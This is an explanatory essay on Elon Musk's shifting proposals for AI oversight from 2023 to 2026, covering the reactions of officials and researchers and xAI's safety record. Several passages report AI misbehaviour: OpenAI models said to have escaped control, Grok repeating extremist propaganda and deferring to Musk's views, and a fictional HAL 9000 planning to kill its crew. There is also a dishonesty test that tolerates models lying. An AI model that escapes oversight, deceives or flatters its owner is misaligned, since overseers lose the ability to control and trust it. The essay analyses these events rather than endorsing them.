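On 13 September 2023 Musk joined more than 20 technology and civil-society leaders at a closed Senate forum on AI. According to a person in the room cited in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023), he told the senators to worry about "deeper AI" rather than self-driving cars, and about data centers large enough to see from space. He also said he had raised the risks of superintelligence with senior officials in China, a country he had left out of his April outline. Grabien's transcript, *Elon Musk*, records him telling a reporter that a separate AI regulator, similar to the FAA or the Federal Communications Commission, was "likely at some point" and might be "a Department of AI".

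Congress created no such department. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. This was close to Musk's insight stage, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In August 2024 Musk also backed a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it.

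In September 2024 the FAA proposed $633,000 in fines for alleged violations at two SpaceX launches. ProPublica reported that Musk accused the agency of "lawfare", threatened to sue and called on its chief, Mike Whitaker, to resign. The next month Musk said the country needed "garbage collection for regulations that don't make sense", according to Fortune (2024). Whitaker stepped down on the day of Trump's inauguration, and Musk took charge of the administration's drive to cut costs and regulation.

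Some of his complaints had substance. The FAA's launch office had about 160 people and took five months on average to process a license, while launches rose from 26 in 2019 to 157 in 2024. Complaining about these delays was consistent with favoring regulation. The greater problem for his AI proposal is that Musk gained influence over the government that regulated his company. Moriba Jah, an aerospace engineer who had advised the launch office, called this one of the most significant conflicts of interest he had seen. AI companies could seek similar influence over an AI agency.

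### Rivals as reviewers

By July 2026 Musk no longer wanted government officials to lead. He told The Economist that the heads of the leading AI companies should hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and that each company should give its competitors a week or two to examine a new frontier model before releasing it. The government would act only if a company did not address a flagged problem. He wanted the system "immediately", and thought even six months was a long time to wait.

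In 2026, Musk doubted that an official without deep technical knowledge could judge "whether something should be released or not", and he treated that lack of knowledge as a reason to rely on someone else. In 2023, he had wanted the government to acquire the knowledge first.

Musk expanded the plan at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September 2026. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies, and suggested that they test one another's models for deception and for help with biological or nuclear weapons, according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026). Each company would have "competitors grading your homework". Including Chinese laboratories fills a gap in the 2023 outline, though *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that a sweeping AI deal between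 the US and Chinese governments was unlikely.

The idea addresses what went wrong at Boeing, where the people who knew enough to check the plane worked for the company that wanted to sell it. A rival has similar knowledge and a reason to find faults, but it also has a reason to exaggerate them to delay a competitor, or to overlook them if it expects the same favor in return. A week or two may be too short to find a fault that appears only after long use. Companies would also have to show rivals their unreleased models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, do not do this, and Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that xAI was not a member.

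Two days before the summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Musk wrote on X, "Dario is right," according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Amodei's plan went further than Musk's. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* that Amodei called for government regulation and wanted independent evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" to AI companies, with offices and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to admitting evaluators. Musk's post does not show how much of the plan he accepted. Earlier that month, he had argued at a G20 meeting that new technology should be "default legal" and that heavy regulation favors established companies, according to *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion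 Humanoid Robots* (2026), a video summary on the forum Free Republic.

Other executives were divided. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body modeled on the one that polices US stockbrokers. His proposal is closer to the agency Musk proposed in 2023 than Musk's own newer plan is. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted no new laws at all.

### US oversight in late 2026

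The United States still has no AI equivalent of the FAA. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers of the most capable models could let the government examine them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Those tests cover less than the danger Musk described, since a model could be hard to control without being good at cyberattacks.

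The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without existing legal authority or a new act of Congress. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which stayed unavailable until July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

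Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to licensing in practice, because a company that has watched the government pull a competitor's product is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. The Center for American Progress is left of center, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. The government finished its framework in August without publishing it, and in October Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

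The government has thus gained some of the insight Musk asked for in 2023, and some power to stop a release, but without the public rulemaking that was supposed to come between the two. An aircraft maker can read the standard its design has to meet and can challenge a refusal in court. Conner wants Congress to give AI companies similar protections, including published requirements and judicial review, while letting the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model. He describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this.

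## How the remark was received, and the charge of inconsistency

Musk's proposal for a regulator shared space in the April 2023 coverage with his other remarks to Carlson. CNN reporters Duffy and Maruf opened with his warning of "civilization destruction" and noted in the same sentence that Musk was helping AI to grow through his own companies. The Associated Press story in Fortune led with his plan for a rival to ChatGPT and gave one sentence to his comparison of AI with other machines. National Review led with regulation, particularly his fear that it would come after AI was already "in control". Bateman (2023), writing for the British site UnHerd, began with Musk's complaint about Mark Zuckerberg's election spending, covered AI last and left out the aircraft remark.

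Gizmodo ran the quotation under the headline "The AI I've Been Funding Could Cause 'Civilization Destruction'" and said sarcastically that it was good to have Musk "shepherd us through these dangerous waters". The article mocked Musk but offered no view on how likely such destruction was. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk says his TruthGPT AI is 'unlikely to annihilate' humanity* was also skeptical, partly because Musk had chosen Carlson's show for the announcement. More surprisingly, *Elon Musk Pleads for AI Regulation in Tucker Carlson Interview*, in the conservative outlet PJ Media, admitted that state regulation was "a dirty word" to many on the right but said AI called for "some ideological flexibility".

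Musk followed up with a post saying that anyone who puts the risk at zero "is an idiot". That is easier to defend than what he said on air, because a one-in-a-trillion risk is above zero but would not justify a federal agency.

### Carlson's "deeper problem"

Carlson promoted the interview on *Fox & Friends* on the Monday it aired. He repeated Musk's fear that AI could destroy everything, then turned to politics. "The deeper problem", he said, was that AI would "control our understanding of reality", and that its makers could program it to lie for political effect. He thought this could swing elections, and Fox News reported that he saw it as an "attack on democracy". He also said, incorrectly, that Microsoft and Google owned ChatGPT, which belonged to OpenAI, a competitor of Google.

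Musk told Carlson that OpenAI was "training AI to lie" by making ChatGPT politically correct, and that "the path to AI dystopia is AI trained to be deceptive", as National Review quoted him. He therefore sees political bias and the end of civilization as connected. He has a point about deception, because a company that can't trust its model's answers will struggle to test it for anything else. But a chatbot that leans left or avoids a subject isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. Musk went much further on Joe Rogan's podcast that October, speculating that an AI with the wrong ideology might decide to make humanity extinct. He did not explain how, according to Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023).

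Carlson's emphasis also changes what the remedy should be. Musk announced a competing chatbot with different opinions, which is a reasonable answer if the problem is a chatbot with liberal ones. But if the problem is a machine that nobody can switch off, another company building powerful AI doesn't solve it and may make it worse.

### What AI researchers said

None of the CNN, Associated Press and *National Review* stories quoted an AI researcher or a lawmaker on whether Musk was right. Researchers had responded directly to the version of the warning he gave in a 2017 speech. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected five replies for Discover magazine within days.

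Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called Musk's "obsession" with existential risk a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. He wanted better public education instead of a new agency, and said AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales found Musk alarmist. Walsh had surveyed 300 leading researchers, and most thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. He expected safety researchers to have safeguards ready by then. But he agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating immediately, beginning with "the stupid AI we have today", such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons.

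The writer Martin Ford considered the worry legitimate but thought the danger was at least 30 to 50 years away, and he feared that restrictions would make the United States lose its race with China. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford wanted a wider range of people involved in developing AI. Raja Chatila, who chaired an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, saw a more immediate risk in companies that put growth ahead of society.

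Walsh and Ford were reassuring because they thought there were decades to spare. In 2017, Scharping illustrated the state of the art with a security robot that had just driven into a fountain. The assumption that decades remained has looked poor since the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

The argument about distraction doesn't depend on a date. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a coauthor of the White House's AI Bill of Rights, made it again in September 2023, about extinction warnings in general. "There's no science in X risk [existential risk]," he told TheStreet, in an article the Chinook Observer republished. He wanted governments to deal first with harms already under way, such as algorithmic discrimination. His argument about priorities is serious, but it does not show that the risk is negligible.

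### Warning and building

According to a Nevada filing cited by the Associated Press, Musk registered his AI company on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the pause letter. TechCentral reported that he was hiring researchers away from Google by the time he met Carlson. He told Carlson that he was "starting late" but would try to create "a third option" beside Google and OpenAI. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) covered the launch of the company, xAI, that July. Its website listed 12 men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or its DeepMind laboratory. Musk had also acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project, according to an earlier Financial Times report.

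Musk continued to warn about AI as xAI grew. GZERO Media wrote in November 2023 that he had "long played it both ways", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported that he was raising billions of dollars for xAI while putting the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20%. He later merged xAI with X, formerly Twitter, and then with SpaceX.

| Date | What Musk said about the danger | What he was building |
|---|---|---|
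| March 2023 | Signs the letter calling for a six-month pause | Incorporates X.AI |
| April 2023 | Compares AI with mismanaged aircraft design | Announces TruthGPT in the same interview |
| July 2023 | | Launches xAI |
| November 2023 | Tells the British prime minister that AI could be "the most destructive force in history" | Releases the chatbot Grok to testers |
| October 2024 | Gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" | Raises billions for xAI |
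| July 2026 | Calls the risk "not zero" | Runs SpaceX, now publicly listed and the owner of xAI |
| August 2026 | Calls uncontrollable AI inevitable | Takes over Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion |

The letter's proposed six-month pause would have lasted until late September 2023, and Musk launched xAI in the middle of that period. Strictly speaking, he didn't break the letter's terms, because the first version of Grok was weaker than GPT-4. But a company that starts late benefits most when the leaders pause. Reid Hoffman, a cofounder of LinkedIn, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed a call for a pause while speeding up his own effort. Hoffman also had a stake, as a cofounder of the startup Inflection AI and a former member of OpenAI's board.

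Musk may be a hypocrite who does what he asks others not to do, or he may profit from the warning, perhaps because it slows his rivals. Either would be a reason to trust him less, but neither would make his claim false. A tobacco executive who says cigarettes cause cancer is right, even if he is about to start selling nicotine patches. The date on a company filing is therefore not evidence against the claim. To refute it, a critic has to show that AI can't destroy civilization or that the chance is too small to matter.

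Commercial motive also does not explain well how the warnings began. PJ Media dates a dinner between Musk and President Obama to February 2015. If Musk made his private plea for regulation there, he did so months before he helped to found OpenAI. Commercial motive better explains his recent optimism. In July 2026 Minton Beddoes told him that SpaceX's prospectus appeared to show AI bringing in most of the company's future revenue, and The Economist commented that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

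### Would a curious AI spare people?

Musk's first defense was that his AI would be safer than the others. He told Carlson that an AI that cared about understanding the universe was unlikely to wipe out humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe". Bateman reports that Musk compared this to how people could exterminate chimpanzees but choose not to.

The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni replied that models "can't be curious because they're not sentient", according to the Chinook Observer. This is not the best objection, because engineers already reward programs for reaching unfamiliar situations and call this curiosity without supposing that the programs feel anything. A superintelligence could be curious in that sense.

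Showing that interest would lead to protection is much harder. Biologists find frogs interesting and still dissect them. A curious AI might learn all it wanted from a few thousand captive people, or from experiments that nobody would agree to, or it might find something more interesting to do with the planet. Musk's example of chimpanzees also weakens his argument. Few of the people who harmed chimpanzees wanted the species to die out, but it is endangered, largely because of hunting and forest clearing, and for decades scientists infected captive chimpanzees with hepatitis to study the disease.

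Musk was still using the example in October 2026, in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson for the podcast *The Builders*. According to an edited Chinese version of the interview on the site Huxiu, he now compared people to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which humans watch from a distance and mostly leave alone. He also brought up HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the purpose of the trip from them, and it satisfies both by planning to deliver them dead. Musk concluded that nobody should force an AI to lie. The story is a good argument against giving a powerful machine contradictory orders, but a machine that always told the truth could still plan to get rid of people.

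### "Join the club"

By July 2026 Musk relied more on a second defense, that nobody can stop AI. "All roads lead to acceleration of AI," he told The Economist, so a person could "be sad about it" or "join the club". He played down the pause letter, describing himself as one of about 500 signatories, less than half the true number. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) pointed out that he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped. According to the Huxiu text, he gave Isaacson a more constructive version in October, saying that no individual can halt the race but that a participant, unlike a bystander, has some means of correcting the technology.

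Other AI executives reason the same way. Isaacson found that they feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause, according to EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026). Each may be right that his own company can't stop alone, but that doesn't mean they couldn't stop together, as the pause letter proposed. Musk's plan for rivals to test one another's models already relies on their ability to cooperate, and in September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

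Musk's own career is poor evidence that taking part makes AI safer. He told The Economist that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic then split off from OpenAI, and that his actions had, without his intending it, "really accelerated AI". The Chinese technology site TMTPost treats this irony as the theme of the whole Isaacson interview. Musk has set up xAI as a second counterweight. In the Huxiu text, he also describes meeting Anthropic's staff to judge their character, then supplying the company with computing power when it was short. This may give him some influence over Anthropic, but the extra computing power also speeds up the AI race.

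Musk had another kind of influence in early 2025, when he spent four months in the White House. He later said with regret that he had stayed away from his companies for too long and should have "focused on AI a little sooner" (Allen, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*).

In August 2026 he put it most bluntly, telling Cursor employees that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, replied that if nobody can control it, there is no reason to care who builds it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had made the same objection in IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care*, saying that uncontrolled superintelligence is "equally bad, no matter who makes it come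 into existence".

Musk's answer to the charge of inconsistency is that developers should give a superintelligence good values before it takes control, much as parents do with children who will one day be stronger than they are. If so, it matters a great deal who builds it. But this answer justifies xAI only if the company is better than its rivals at giving an AI the intended values.

### xAI's safety record

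Grok's public failures appear to support the charge of inconsistency. Landymore lists racist statements, white supremacist conspiracy theories and posts in which the chatbot called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler. The Hitler posts appeared in July 2025, after xAI had instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. The company apologized and blamed an update that had led Grok to echo extremist posts on X for 16 hours. Musk had complained to Carlson that political correctness was teaching ChatGPT to lie, but his attempt to remove political correctness from Grok led it to repeat Nazi propaganda.

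In the same week, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, which fits poorly with the aim of seeking the truth. Musk said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would want to be there to see it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and of children, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation.

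None of these failures came close to a loss of control, and the escape of OpenAI's models was more alarming in that respect. But the failures show that xAI could not reliably set a chatbot's values, which should be far easier than setting a superintelligence's.

xAI has taken some precautions. At its launch it named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. In 2025 it began publishing Grok's standing instructions so that outsiders can check them, and that August it adopted a risk management framework that covers help with biological and chemical weapons. The framework also limits dishonesty, as measured by a test that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. xAI accepts a model that lies in fewer than half of the cases, which is a low standard for a company whose theory of safety depends on truthfulness.

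The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, graded seven AI companies on safety in July 2025. It gave xAI a D, the same as Meta and better than two Chinese companies that failed. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.
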